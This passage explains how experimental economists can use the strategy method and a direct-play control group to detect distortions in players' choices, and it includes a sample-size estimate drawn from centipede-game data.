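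The strategy method is more useful for studying decisions that play rarely reaches. If a player can move more than once, the experimenter should normally ask for full strategies. This takes less work than you might expect from the number of plans, because the player answers only one question per decision. But some answers can't affect the player's earnings, so people may give them little thought. Letting people play directly first, as Selten did, can help them understand what they are planning for.

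It is also worth having a separate group play directly as a check. The experimenter can then compare choices at the decisions that both groups reach, and look for three signs of distortion:

- If reduced strategies give different results from both full strategies and direct play, the number of options is probably affecting people's choices.
- If both kinds of plan differ from direct play, seeing the other player's move may matter.
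- If plans look more random than direct play at decisions that people think unlikely to arise, they may be taking less care over those decisions.

The check needs many people to detect a small difference. In Hu and colleagues' games, endings typically varied by about 1.3 stages within a single game. With a separate group for each method, an experimenter would need roughly 1,300 games per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 stages. A small experiment that finds no difference can rule out an effect as large as the one in the dirty-faces game, but not one as small as the average effect in the centipede games.
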